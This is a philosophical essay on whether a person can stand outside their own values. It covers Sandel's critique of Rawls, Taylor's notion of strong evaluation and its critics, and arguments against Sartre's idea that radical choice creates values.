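# Can a person stand outside their own values? The critique of the self that chooses its ends

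## The self that chooses its values, and what its critics deny

Moral and political philosophers have long disagreed about how a person relates to his own values. On one view, a person is a detached chooser, a self that has its identity apart from its values and selects them from outside. On the rival view, nobody is like this. A person finds that he already regards some goods as higher than his wishes, he reasons with their help, and he would not be the person he is without them. The rival view owes most to the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, the American political theorist Michael Sandel, the Scottish-born philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, and the novelist and Oxford philosopher Iris Murdoch. Few thinkers have accepted the first view under that description, so part of the dispute is over who holds it.

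### The detached chooser

The critics' usual target is the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls asked which principles should govern a society whose members disagree about how to live. He imagined a meeting, the original position, at which the parties settle the basic terms of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties do not know their personal characteristics, their conceptions of the good, or their social and historical circumstances. They keep a general knowledge of psychology, economics and the other sciences, and they choose the conception of justice that would serve them best from a list of the major ones. The German social philosopher Axel Honneth (1995), in *The Limits of Liberalism*, describes their reasoning as a problem in decision theory. People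 who cannot know their future place in society will want a guarantee of primary goods, such as liberties and income, that almost any plan of life needs. So they agree on two principles. One gives everyone the greatest equal liberty, and the other allows economic inequality only where it benefits the worst off.

The parties therefore choose the rules of their common life without knowing what ends any of them has. Rawls seems to describe persons in a matching way at the end of section 84, where he wrote that "the self is prior to the ends which are affirmed by it". He was arguing against theories that first define the good and then define right action as whatever produces most of it. His example is hedonism, which names pleasure as the single end and treats everything else about a person, even his attachments, as a means to it. Rawls replied that no single aim can settle all of a person's choices,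 so the unity of a life must come from somewhere else. In section 85 he located it in the coherence of the person's plan of life, which rests on a desire to follow the principles of rational choice within the bounds of justice. He wrote that a moral person is "a subject with ends he has chosen".

Sandel read these passages as a theory of what a person is. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) he described Rawls's self, in words that Honneth quotes, as "a subject of possession, individuated in advance and given prior to its ends". Such a self owns its values and could give up any of them while remaining who it was. Sandel later extended the charge to American public life. *The Constitution of the Procedural Republic* (Sandel, 1997) describes a liberalism in which freedom is the right to pursue one's own ends, whatever they are, while respecting the same right in others, and in which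 government stays neutral between moral and religious outlooks. Sandel found this liberalism in a 1985 Supreme Court opinion, in which Justice Stevens held that a religious belief deserves respect only if it is "the product of free and voluntary choice by the faithful". Many believers would not describe their faith this way, because they think it has a claim on them that they never chose. In an essay drawn from a 1996 lecture, Sandel gave the liberal figure its best-known description, "an independent self, unencumbered by moral or communal ties it has not chosen".

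Economists assume less about the person who chooses. Rosenberg, in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (2009), writes that in microeconomics preferences and expectations together determine what a person chooses. Economists usually set aside where the preferences came from and whether they are good. Stigler and Becker, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), went further and proposed that economists treat basic tastes as stable and much the same in everybody, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. This agent has values he did not choose, and chooses only goods. Like the chooser whom Sandel found in Rawls, he is separate from his values, which serve as data for something that calculates or selects.

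Sandel's history of antitrust law in the 1997 lecture shows the difference this separation can make. Louis Brandeis, an early twentieth-century reformer, wanted to break up monopolies because he thought small shopkeepers and manufacturers had the independence of mind that citizens need. Thurman Arnold, who ran federal antitrust enforcement from 1938 to 1943, brought more cases than all his predecessors combined, but his aim was to lower the price of pork chops and plumbing. Arnold started from what consumers wanted, while Brandeis thought that an economy also shapes what people are like, and so what they come to want.

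### Four claims against the picture

Put in order, the critique consists of four claims.

1. A person recognises the highest goods before he can give reasons for them.
2. His practical reasoning, that is, his reasoning about what to do, depends on that recognition.
3. These goods partly constitute him: they help to make him who he is, and are more than things he has.
4. He therefore cannot survey them from outside and measure them against his preferences.

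Suppose a litigant offers a court interpreter a month's pay to slant her translation of one answer. She sees at once that she must not do it, without weighing fidelity against the money. If pressed for a reason, she might manage only a few words about what interpreting is. When she then considers whether to report the offer or withdraw from the case, she judges which facts matter by the faithfulness she owes the witness. If she had taken the money without a qualm, her friends might have felt that they had never known her.

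A defender of the detached chooser can accept much of claim 1, since people feel drawn to all sorts of things, including bad ones, before they can defend them. But the word "recognises" implies more than this, because a person can recognise only what is there, so a sceptic would prefer "feels". Claim 2 is a stronger challenge to the detached chooser. If every comparison needs a standard, and a person's standards come from goods he already acknowledges, then a chooser who has set all those goods aside has no standard left to choose by.

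Claim 3 leads to the same conclusion for a different reason, because without a person's values there would be nobody left to choose. This holds only for what philosophers call practical identity, meaning who someone is in terms of what he stands for. A man who loses his faith still has the same name and debts, but he may be a different person in this practical sense.

Claim 4 conflates being unable to step outside one's values with being unable to trade them off against each other. Someone might be unable to step outside his values and still trade one off against another, as people do when they take better-paid work far from their parents. The claim that the highest goods resist such weighing therefore needs a separate argument, which claims 2 and 3 don't supply.

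Taylor provides most of the critique's vocabulary. He uses "strong evaluation" for people's judging their own desires as higher or lower by a standard that does not depend on what they want, and "framework" for the background of distinctions against which they do so. Sandel provides the attack on Rawls and the sharpest version of claim 3, that some attachments are part of the person who has them. MacIntyre adds history, arguing that a person reasons from inside practices, a life story and a tradition that were all under way before he arrived. Murdoch shifts attention from choosing to seeing. She holds that the way someone has been looking at the people around him has mostly settled his choice by the time he comes to make it.

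Murdoch, Taylor, Sandel and MacIntyre are less of a school than listing them together suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the last three with Michael Walzer as critics of Rawls who drew on Aristotle and Hegel. Murdoch drew on Plato, and she wrote her main essays on the subject in the 1960s, before Rawls's book appeared, against existentialists and against British philosophers who put the will at the centre of morality. The good she describes belongs to no community, and a person may have to look past his community to see it. MacIntyre holds that goods come to people through particular traditions, which can conflict, and he thinks modern liberal society has lost the setting in which talk of such goods made sense. Taylor has a much more favourable view of the modern world and counts its ideals of freedom and ordinary family life among the real goods. In a passage that Honneth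 quotes, Sandel describes a self "awash with possible purposes and ends" that has to find out where its own boundaries lie. He treats this as a kind of self-knowledge, but it still takes reflection, and the critique has to leave room for that.

### What "standing outside" can mean

How much the four claims rule out depends on what "standing outside one's values" means. The phrase covers at least three activities, and arguments on this subject often shift between them.

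Piecemeal revision means standing outside one value to question it while still relying on others. A man raised to think that a father should be feared may come to doubt it because he also believes that nobody should frighten the weak. None of the four critics denies that people do this, and Rawls describes deliberation in a similar way, writing that we "choose between future desires in the light of our existing desires".

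Critics argue that wholesale detachment, which means suspending all of one's values at once and then choosing among them, is impossible. The original position does not require such detachment. Its parties keep an interest in liberty and in the means to use it, and without some such interest they could not rank one set of principles above another. The real people who carry out the exercise also keep their values. They agree to leave certain facts about themselves out of one argument, as a juror leaves out what he read in the newspaper.

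Describing one's values as facts, without being moved by them, is different again, and people can clearly do it, at least with one value at a time. A woman might report that she comes from thrifty people and winces at waste as neutrally as she would give her blood group. While she speaks this way, thrift gives her no reason to do anything. The report may lead her to doubt the value, for instance if she notices that she learned thrift from people who were afraid. But she needs some other value, perhaps a dislike of living by inherited fear, to turn the doubt into a reason for change. Description alone cannot produce a verdict on a value, so it gives the detached chooser no standpoint from which to choose.

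### A thesis about selves and a thesis about states

The four claims are about what a person is, which is a separate question from what a state may do, though Sandel tied the two together. Honneth breaks Sandel's case against Rawls into two steps. The first is that nobody is an unsituated chooser. The second is that liberals need the unsituated chooser to hold that "the right is prior to the good", meaning that a society can settle everyone's rights without first deciding which ways of life are best. It would make sense to protect each person from his neighbours' influence while he chose his ends if people chose them alone. But Sandel reasoned that if people find their ends in a shared life, the shared life should come first.

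Honneth accepts that people get their values from their families and communities, but denies that it follows that shared goods come before equal rights in politics. People still have to come to terms with the values they were given, and without legal liberties and a basic standard of living, those around them can force the answer. Equal rights may therefore come first in politics even if shared goods come first in the making of a person. Sandel had suggested that communitarians could defend the American civil rights movement as winning full membership for citizens "wrongly excluded" from the life of the nation. Honneth, arguing on Rawls's behalf, asks what "wrongly" could rest on if not a standard of equal rights for all. Proof that people are detached choosers would not show that governments ought to be neutral either, since a detached chooser can choose badly and a paternalist might wish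 to help him.

The critics' own politics support this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Communitarianism* record that Taylor and Walzer call themselves liberals, that Sandel prefers the label "republican", and that MacIntyre denied ever having been a communitarian. In *Charles Taylor Responds*, Taylor complained that "liberal" and "communitarian" have "no agreed sense" in the debate.

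Many liberals reject the detached chooser, and several scholars deny that Rawls believed in one. Michael Rosen, in *Liberalism, Republicanism and the Public Philosophy of American Democracy*, points out that Sandel set up two extremes, a self that is nothing more than its current desires and a Kantian self that stands behind all its attributes, and then assigned Rawls the Kantian one. Rosen places Rawls between them, reading "prior to its ends" to mean only that no single set of aims fixes who a person is once and for all. Rawls's own writing gives this reading good support. In section 85 he wrote that a person shapes his aims "not all at once but only gradually" and that people drawing up a plan of life do not start from nothing. In section 86 he added that nobody can simply decide at a given moment to change his whole system of ends. In *Unity of self*, Reidy (2014) even describes the Rawlsian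 person as saying who she is by stating her ends and purposes, which closely resembles Sandel's own view. Rawls later presented his theory as a political conception of justice that needs no particular account of the self.

In a doctoral thesis, Pawlett Howell argues that the idea of life as a rational plan commits Rawls to a "rationalistic voluntarism", in which reason and will together still determine a person's good. The passages about gradual change rule out wholesale detachment, which Sandel was wrong to attribute to Rawls, but they do not fully answer Howell's charge. A person who arrived at all his ends through slow and sensible choices would still have chosen them all, and the critics hold that some of his ends were never his to choose.

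## Judging desires by their worth

The critique depends on a difference between valuing something and merely wanting it. Without that difference, a person's highest values would only be his strongest preferences, and an economist could treat them as data. Taylor drew the distinction in the 1970s by adapting an account of the will that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt had published a few years earlier.

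### Wanting to want

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that persons differ from other creatures that have desires and make choices because persons also have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have a first-order desire. In one of his examples, a doctor who treats drug addicts thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he may have no wish to take it, and may even arrange things so that he can't.

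The doctor does not want to act on his craving, whereas a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work does want to act on that desire. Frankfurt called the desire that actually moves someone to act his "will", and wanting a particular desire to be one's will a "second-order volition". He thought a creature needs such volitions to be a person, and he called a creature without them a "wanton". Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults act wantonly some of the time. A wanton can be clever and may deliberate at length about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires he acts on.

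Frankfurt illustrated the difference with two addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and fights it. The other has never considered whether he wants the craving to move him. He may also have some desire to abstain, perhaps because of conditioning, but he takes no side in the conflict, so giving in is a defeat only for the first addict.

Frankfurt allowed that a second-order volition need not express any moral stance, so it is unclear why a desire about a desire should have more authority than the desire it is about. The unwilling addict wants the drug and wants not to be moved by that want, and calling one of these "second-order" does not explain why he should side with it. In later articles, as Scanlon observes, Frankfurt asked a similar question about the higher-order elements themselves, and answered it in terms of which of them a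 person identifies with wholeheartedly. In his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) wrote that people may approve or disapprove of the feelings they notice in themselves, and he warned that this inner division makes them less spontaneous and exposes them to psychological disorders. But wholeheartedness concerns how completely someone stands behind a desire. A man may wholeheartedly want revenge, and his sister can still ask him whether that desire deserves his support.

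### Two ways of evaluating a desire

In *Responsibility for Self*, Taylor (1976) agreed with Frankfurt that persons evaluate their own desires, and argued that they do it in two ways. In weak evaluation, a person considers which of several things they want more, or how to fit them together. In strong evaluation, they consider which is worthier, using contrasts such as noble and base, deep and superficial, courageous and cowardly. Taylor revised the paper as *What is Human Agency?* (1977, reprinted 1985). In *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, a study of how the concept developed, the philosopher Michiel Meijer (2018) notes that Taylor also extended evaluation beyond desires to emotions, motives, characters and whole styles of life, which people judge as higher or lower.

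Frankfurt's second-order desires can rest on either weak or strong evaluation, as Taylor's example of overeating shows. One man wants to be rid of his craving for cake because eating it raises his cholesterol and leaves him too heavy to climb the stairs. He has a second-order volition, but he has only weighed the pleasures of cake against other things he wants. Another man feels that the same craving degrades him and wants to be someone whose appetites follow his aspirations. Frankfurt's unwilling addict could be like either man.

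Taylor's simplest case of weak evaluation is a choice between lunch and a swim. Suppose a woman arrives at a lake at noon, hungry and wanting to swim. If she eats now she will miss the swim, and if she waits she can have both, so she waits. She has nothing against eating at noon. The two desires conflict only because of that day's circumstances, and would not have conflicted if she had eaten on the train. She can say what is good about lunch without mentioning swimming.

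Taylor compares this with the case of someone tempted to act like a coward. Suppose a fire breaks out on a ferry, and a deckhand could climb into the first lifeboat while passengers are still below. He might treat his problem as the woman treated hers, weighing his survival against his job and his good name. If those were his only reasons for staying, the conflict would again be an accident of circumstance. If he were certain that nobody would find out, he could run and lose nothing he cared about.

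But suppose he sees running as cowardly, and wants to be brave. Being brave consists partly in not running at moments like this one. If the fire went out, he would no longer be tempted to run, but no change of circumstances could make it brave to abandon the passengers out of fear. Taylor calls this incompatibility "not contingent", because it follows from what the words mean. Nobody can understand courage without understanding cowardice, just as nobody could have the idea of red without some other colour to contrast it with.

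Taylor points out that the deckhand can explain the appeal of running, which is staying alive, without mentioning courage, but he cannot explain what is good about staying without mentioning the kind of act he is refusing. Taylor therefore calls it a "cop-out" to describe the choice as one between safety and reputation, because that description leaves out what makes the higher course desirable.

Two options can exclude each other by definition even when nobody evaluates them strongly. A man who gives up meat to win a bet cannot eat a chop and remain a vegetarian, because of what the word means, yet he sees nothing unworthy in chops. Taylor's other criterion is more useful. In weak evaluation, wanting something is enough to make it good, whereas in strong evaluation a person can judge that something he badly wants is base. This criterion separates the deckhand from the man with the bet, but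 it does not establish that the deckhand is right about running.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much satisfaction they produce, might offer to help the overeater stop seeing his habit as degrading. The utilitarian would say that he may have transferred a childhood fear of punishment, or of losing his parents' love, to the thought of being fat. Once he gets over it, he will see that only his health and enjoyment of life are at stake. Taylor replied that the refusal to use words like "degradation" might itself come from a failure of nerve. He suspected that tough-minded utilitarians also admire a life of clear-eyed calculation as higher than one of comfortable illusion. In 1976 he insisted that one description could be more faithful to reality than the other, though he did not claim to have settled which.

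### The simple weigher

Taylor called someone who evaluates only weakly a "simple weigher". This person can resist an impulse, work out consequences and act on the result, so he is not a wanton in the ordinary sense of the word. Taylor credited him with "reflection, evaluation and will". A strong evaluator may also calculate.

The simple weigher lacks a way to say why one thing is better than another. Most choices are between things that have no common measure, such as a holiday in the north and one in the south. Faced with such a choice, he steps back, lets momentary impulses fade, and finds that one option attracts him more. He can report this preference but say little more about it. A strong evaluator can say that one course is more honest or less petty than another, and other people can then question him about that judgment.

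Taylor thought that the simple weigher lacks depth as well as vocabulary. The simple weigher might learn to use "cowardly" correctly, as an unbeliever can learn what counts as blasphemy, and still not see an act's cowardice as a reason against it. When he considers a desire, he considers how much he would enjoy satisfying it. A strong evaluator also considers what sort of life the desire belongs to and what sort of person acts on it. Taylor wrote that people call someone shallow when he does not care about such questions, or cares only about trivial ones, such as how glamorous his life looks. He concluded that "the complete utilitarian would be an impossibly shallow character", and that nobody could have such a being as a friend, a lover or a confidant.

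The British philosopher P. F. Strawson had described something similar in *Freedom and Resentment*. He wrote that people sometimes take an "objective attitude" to a person, seeing him as someone to manage or treat. While they see him this way, they can fight or negotiate with him, but they cannot quarrel or reason with him. Others might have little choice but to treat a simple weigher like this, because they could offer him a better bargain but could not get him to see that a bargain was shabby.

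This is a good reason to think that the people we know are not simple weighers, but it does not show that a simple weigher is impossible. Taylor granted that he can reflect and has a will, so he can evidently make choices. Nor will the word "shallow" worry him, because it is a term of strong evaluation and he does not evaluate in such terms.

### From human agency to moral reality

Taylor used the concept of strong evaluation for forty years, but Meijer shows that he did not always use it to make the same claim. In his papers of the 1970s and 1980s, the claim was about human agency, and he held that distinguishing between what has higher and lower worth is part of what it means to be a full, normal human agent.

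In *Sources of the Self* (1989), his history of modern identity, Taylor turned to describing moral experience and treated the independence of the standard as a feature of how people experience moral demands. Strong evaluation here includes duty as well as questions about dignity and what makes a life worthwhile, which many moral philosophers had left aside. Taylor used the concept to argue that utilitarians are inconsistent, because they reject the distinction between higher and lower goods yet treat sympathy for all mankind as something people ought to feel, not just something some people do feel.

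According to Meijer, Taylor makes an even stronger claim in his later essays. In *Disenchantment-Reenchantment* (2011), Taylor wrote that strong evaluations are understood to "track some reality", so a person can be wrong about it. He argued that people who see killing as wrong are making a claim to truth and do not think they are reporting a strong feeling. This raised a difficulty he has not resolved. Modern physics describes a universe whose laws make no reference to human concerns, and it is hard to say where higher goods would be in such a universe. Taylor suggests that we may need a richer account of reality, but Meijer concludes that this suggestion is "a question rather than a statement".

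The change Meijer describes is more one of emphasis than of mind, since Taylor was already asking in 1976 whether the overeater's description was faithful to reality. But the three claims need different support. We can learn how courage appears to people by asking them and by examining our own experience. If it appears to have a worth that does not depend on their wishes, this is evidence about their experience. A sceptic can accept this evidence and say that upbringing explains the appearance, much as the utilitarian explained the overeater's sense of degradation. The claim that people *recognise* the highest goods, and do not only feel drawn to them, needs support from the last and least developed stage of Taylor's theory.

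### Flanagan's objections

The American philosopher Owen Flanagan criticized strong evaluation in *Self Expressions* (1996). Meijer sets out Flanagan's criticisms and replies from Taylor's defenders, including the political theorist Ruth Abbey and the philosopher Nicholas Smith.

Flanagan argued that no clear line separates strong evaluators from weak ones, since nobody is purely one or the other. Abbey replied that Taylor never meant every choice to involve strong evaluation. This answers the objection as Flanagan put it, because Taylor's distinction can divide evaluations without dividing people into two groups. Borderline cases remain a problem, however. A woman who scrubs her kitchen every night may find dirt unpleasant, or she may think it squalid to live in, and she may not know which. In a 2002 interview, Taylor offered a partial test when he asked whether one would mind losing a preference.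 Most people would not mind losing a taste for one flavour of ice cream, but they would be horrified at the thought of ceasing to care about torture. The test needs care, because a man who lost his sense of taste would mind very much but would not think any worse of himself. The distinction is unclear in borderline cases, but it still holds in the cases that matter to the critique.

Flanagan also objected that ordinary people often do not evaluate ethically at all. They scratch when they itch, and people with strong ethical convictions plan holidays much as everybody else does. He thought asking them to do otherwise would be "excessively moralistic". Smith answered that Flanagan read Taylor too narrowly, because strong evaluation includes aesthetic and other judgements of worth. Meijer added that Taylor's weak evaluator is an imaginary figure, meant to show what a human being would be like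 without strong evaluation.

Smith is right about the scope of the concept, but his reply means that Taylor can no longer count being articulate among the marks of a strong evaluator. In Taylor's 1976 account, a strong evaluator reflects on his desires and has a vocabulary for ranking them. If strong evaluation requires that much, Flanagan may well be right that many normal people seldom do it. If it requires only being ashamed of some of one's wishes, or admiring somebody, then nearly everyone does it daily, including people who never put it into words, and Taylor's claim about human beings becomes much more plausible. Meijer's point that the weak evaluator is imaginary cannot show how common strong evaluation is, which is a factual question about people.

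The British philosopher Paul Johnston raises a related objection in *The Contradictions of Modern Moral Philosophy* (1999). Someone who wants to be famous can judge his other desires by whether they help him become famous, but this standard depends entirely on his wanting fame. Johnston concluded that a person who rejects ethics can still form intentions and choose. Meijer objects that this assumes the view of value that Taylor was attacking. That may be so, but Taylor had already conceded the main point when he gave the simple weigher a will. Taylor can still say that such a person is not a *full* agent. Laitinen (2008), in *Human agents as strong evaluators*, defends Taylor against both Flanagan and Johnston, and asks what strong evaluation is necessary for, since agency, personhood and identity are different things. He holds that someone entirely without it would be in a pathological state.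 This claim about human health is compatible with Johnston's claim about what is logically possible.

Flanagan's remaining objection was that a concept this broad would include snobs. A man convinced that his class, clothes and manners are superior does judge desires as higher and lower. Meijer accepts this and says that it is Taylor's point. He adds that this does not mean that anything goes, because strong evaluation is about goods that people ought to desire whether or not they do. But the snob still meets every condition Taylor set, because he believes exactly this about good breeding. He thinks that people who do not care for it are missing something, and he would despise himself if he stopped caring.

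The snob is therefore no counterexample, since "strong evaluation" describes a way of judging, whether or not the judgments are good. Taylor's remark about people preoccupied with glamour shows that he knew a person could apply standards of worth and still be shallow. The snob is a harder problem for anyone who hopes to infer what is valuable from how people value things. Taylor argued in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1995) that some ends are so central to us that we cannot be lucid about ourselves without acknowledging that we value them. The snob could say the same of rank. To show that he is mistaken, Taylor would have to establish that rank is not a higher good, which a description of strong evaluation cannot do.

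### The word "evaluation"

Taylor came to regret the name he had given the concept. In a 1994 reply to his commentators, quoted by Meijer, he wrote that "my mistake was in using the word 'evaluation'" and that he should find another term. He never did, and still used the old one in *The Language Animal* (2016).

Taylor was uneasy about the word "evaluation" from the start. In *Responsibility for Self*, he remarked that it belongs to a vocabulary that became common after Nietzsche, and that because it comes from a verb, it suggests that people produce their values by evaluating. Taylor meant nearly the opposite. The deckhand does not give courage its worth by thinking about it, and if he ran, he would fall short of a standard that existed before he thought about it. Meijer finds the misreading Taylor feared in Flanagan's remark about people who "don't go in for strong evaluation", which implies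 that strong evaluation is optional.

Taylor worried that if people's values depend on their having adopted them, those values ultimately depend on a choice made for no reason, because any reason for the choice would itself be a value that nobody had chosen.

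## Why choice cannot create the highest values

Taylor called a choice made without any standard "radical". If people could choose this way, they could set aside everything they valued and choose again, and whatever they chose would become valuable because they had chosen it. Taylor tested this idea on a story told by the French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre.

### Sartre's student

In his lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) contrasted human beings with a paper-knife, whose maker knows beforehand what it is for. He held that no God designed human beings, so they have no purpose until they give themselves one by what they do.

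Sartre illustrated this with a pupil who had come to him for advice. The young man's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him. His father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans and had quarrelled with his mother, who now lived only for her remaining son. He could leave for England to join the Free French, or stay and help his mother to live. He was sure to help one person if he stayed, whereas leaving would mean serving a whole nation, with the risk that he would get stuck in a camp in Spain or spend the war filling in forms.

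Sartre considered each guide the student might consult. As a Christian, he should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but he would still have to decide whether he owed more to his mother or to the men fighting, and which road was harder. Under Immanuel Kant's ethics, he should treat people as ends and never merely as means. But if he stayed, he might be using the soldiers who fought on his behalf, and if he left, he might be treating his mother as a means. The student thought he should follow his feelings, and stay if he loved his mother enough. Sartre objected that only staying could prove such a love, so the student could not use it to decide whether to stay. He could not pass the decision to an adviser either, because someone who consults a priest of the Resistance already knows roughly what he will hear. The student likewise had known what Sartre would say: "You are free, therefore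 choose, that is to say, invent."

Sartre gives two different accounts in the lecture of what the student has to invent. When telling the story, he says that values may be too abstract to decide a particular case. This suggests that the student does owe something to his mother and to France, and only has to invent an answer to which comes first. Elsewhere Sartre goes further, saying that a commander who orders an attack realises that the course he takes "has value only because it is chosen", and that anyone who claims that certain values impose themselves on him is deceiving himself. To critics who said that self-chosen values cannot be serious, he answered that he was sorry, but that once he had excluded God, somebody had to invent values.

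### Taylor's dilemma

In *Responsibility for Self*, Taylor accepted that the student's predicament was cruel, but thought it was evidence against Sartre. He wrote that the student faces a dilemma "only because the claims themselves are not created by radical choice" (quoted in Middelkoop, 2020, *A Phenomenological Defence of Radical Re-evaluation*).

If the student's choice created the claims, his mother's need and the cause of France would have a hold on him only because he had decided that they should. He could then end his trouble by cancelling one of these decisions. Taylor added that the student could also create an agonising dilemma over whether to buy an ice cream, and then abolish it. If his mother and his country instead have a claim on him whatever he decides, that explains why he is torn, but it also means that he did not choose some of his values.

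The student's feelings after he decides may support Taylor's argument. If he stays, he may feel that he owes the friends who went something, such as an explanation or money for their families. This would be strange if their claim on him had existed only until he decided against it. Middelkoop concludes that only strong evaluators could need to make a radical choice. He also says that a dilemma arises only when the two claims are equally strong, but Taylor's argument doesn't require this. A man can be sure that he ought to stay with his dying mother and still feel that he is letting his comrades down.

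The same lecture contains a possible defence. Sartre distinguished conscious decisions, such as joining a party or getting married, from "a prior and more spontaneous decision" that such acts usually express. Perhaps the student cannot cancel his mother's claim that afternoon because it comes from a choice he has been living out for years. But if he made that choice for a reason, something already mattered to him when he made it. If he made it for no reason, cannot undo it at will and does not remember making it, it is hard to see how choosing to love his mother differs from finding that he loves her.

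A sceptic can still say that the student feels bound because of his upbringing, just as the utilitarian said that the overeater felt degraded because of hers or his. If the sceptic is right, Sartre is wrong to say that the student invented these values, but Taylor cannot yet say that the student recognised anything.

### Choice and whim

A choice that rests on no standard is also hard to tell from a whim. Suppose the student leaves, and his mother writes to ask why. If he mentions his brother, he gives a reason that counted before he chose. If he writes that he chose to go and that choosing made it right, she will probably conclude that he had no reason.

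Sartre expected this charge. He denied that he was repeating the novelist André Gide's theory of the *acte gratuit*, an act done without any motive, because Gide had left out the situation in which a person has to act. Someone able to have children, he argued, has to take some attitude to that fact, and even refusing to choose is a choice for which he is responsible. Sartre compared moral choice to painting, where an artist follows no rule laid down beforehand about what to paint, yet nobody calls a canvas by Picasso irresponsible.

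Sartre's point about situations shows that choices are unavoidable and that a lot may depend on them. But a man whom a kidnapper forces to bet his life on one of two horses may still choose arbitrarily, by the colour of the jockey's cap. The comparison with painting helps Sartre more, because it suggests how someone can work without rules and still do better or worse. A painter may not know what a picture needs until she is halfway through it. But when she scrapes off a blue because it makes the face look lifeless, she has seen that the blue is wrong, and she could not have made it right by deciding to like it.

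Morriston, in *Freedom, Determinism, and Chance in the Early Philosophy of Sartre*, raises a similar problem with Sartre's claim that nothing causes a person's choices, not even that person's own desires and beliefs. Morriston points out that an act without a cause might happen by mere chance, in which case nobody would be responsible for it. The objection about whims would apply even if every choice had a cause, because whims have causes too, but someone acting on a whim still lacks a reason why his choice was worth making.

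Sartre denied objective moral judgement but, as a critic in The New York Review of Books notes, he made an absolute of good faith, which means admitting to oneself that one is free. He judged two fictional heroines by this standard. In George Eliot's *The Mill on the Floss*, Maggie Tulliver gives up the man she loves because he is engaged to someone else. Sartre thought that Stendhal's La Sanseverina would have taken him, but he judged the two women's moralities equivalent because both aimed at freedom. He called people cowards if they hid from their freedom. If a person could make good faith worthless by deciding against it, Sartre would have no grounds for this reproach. He said that calling self-deception an error is only a judgement of truth, but he admitted that he was making a moral judgement when he called people cowards.

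### MacIntyre on choosing without criteria

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre traced the idea of a choice without criteria to *Either/Or* (1843), by the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. Kierkegaard's book presents the papers of two invented authors. One, called A, speaks for the aesthetic life, in which a person tries to lose himself in the experience of the moment, as a romantic lover does. The other, a judge, speaks for the ethical life, which he illustrates with marriage and its lasting duties. Kierkegaard does not say in his own voice which life is better.

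MacIntyre imagined a reader who has not yet adopted either the ethical or the aesthetic life. Someone tells him that the ethical life serves duty. If he already counts this as a reason, he is already living ethically. If he does not, he has to choose whether to count it, and nothing can guide him, because he would face the same question about any reason offered for the choice. The same happens if someone recommends the aesthetic life for its pleasures. So the reader must adopt his first principles for no reason.

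The ethical life is supposed to have authority over people whatever they feel like doing. MacIntyre's example is someone who decides to fast. If she does it for her health or her religion, the rule has as much authority as her reasons give it. If she adopted it for no reason, she can drop it whenever it doesn't suit her, which is how A treats everything. MacIntyre concluded that a person cannot adopt the ethical life for no reason and also regard it as binding.

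Kierkegaard may not have believed in such a choice. In one of his letters to A, on the aesthetic validity of marriage, the judge argues that marriage can preserve what a lover values in first love. A could find this persuasive before he accepted any duties. If this is how a person moves from one life to the other, MacIntyre was wrong about the book. His argument would still apply to anyone who thinks people choose their first principles without reasons. The judge's letter would then be an example of what the critics recommend, since it starts from something A already cares about.

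MacIntyre's argument also assumes that a principle can get its authority only from the reasons for adopting it. Promises seem to be an exception. A woman who promises on impulse to drive her neighbour to the hospital every Thursday has to do it, even if she cannot say why she offered. But the promise binds her because the neighbour now relies on her, and her choice did not make it wrong to let down someone who relies on her. People can give themselves new obligations by choosing, provided that some things already matter.

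### Why some choices matter more than others

In *The Ethics of Authenticity*, Taylor (1991) argued that choosing can make something significant only if some things are already significant. He was responding to people who believe that everyone should be true to themselves and conclude that no one may criticise another person's values. Taylor agreed that being true to oneself is a worthwhile ideal, so he asked what must be true for anyone to live up to it.

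People who want to know what makes them original look for differences that matter. Taylor pointed out that he might be the only person with exactly 3,732 hairs on his head, but that nobody would learn who he was from that. The number would matter if it were sacred in his society. Playing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata like no one else would also matter. But he could not make wiggling his toes in warm mud the most significant thing a person can do just by deciding that it was. Other people would not understand the claim unless he explained it, for instance by saying that mud is the element of the world spirit, and they could then ask whether the explanation is true.

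Taylor applied the same argument to the ideal of choosing one's own life. Someone who orders steak and chips instead of poutine for lunch would be ridiculous if he boasted of having created himself by that choice. People admire someone who shapes her own life because they think it is courageous to do so instead of going along with the crowd, and they do not think they made this true by choosing. But in Taylor's view, if all her options were as trivial as the lunch menu, it would not matter whether she chose or conformed, so some questions have to be important whether or not she thinks they are.

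Taylor thought that people who ignore the limits of choice as a source of value can undermine causes they support. Some people defend homosexual relationships by saying that all options are equally worthy because people choose them freely. Taylor replied that this treats sexual orientation like a preference for blonds or brunettes, which nobody criticises only because nobody thinks it matters. To defend the equal worth of gay relationships, he said, one has to consider what such relationships are like. The defence he criticised also describes most people's experience poorly, since few people feel that they chose their orientation.

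Taylor wrote that he had shown only that people need some concerns beyond themselves, not that they must take any particular one seriously. His example of the sacred number suggests a further limit. The number would matter to a man in that society whether or not he chose it, because the people around him held it sacred. So the argument rules out the idea that one person can make something significant by decree, but not the idea that a whole society can do so over several centuries without anyone intending it.

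### When choice only settles the conflict

Sartre's defenders can fall back on the more modest of the two accounts in his lecture, in which the student's choice settles the conflict between two claims without creating either claim. Baiasu (2021) gives some support for a less extreme reading than the critics', arguing that Sartre's account of freedom is more radical than Kant's, but in a different sense from the usual one, and without the implausible consequences people criticise it for.

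On the modest account, the student can answer his mother's letter. He can give a reason for whichever course he takes, and lacks only a reason why it should outweigh the other. Taylor could accept this. In *Responsibility for Self* he allowed that a person might have to choose radically *between* strong evaluations, and denied only that anyone could make a radical choice *of* them. Morality can also still limit what the student does, since it may permit him to go or to stay but forbid him to stay at home and inform on his neighbours.

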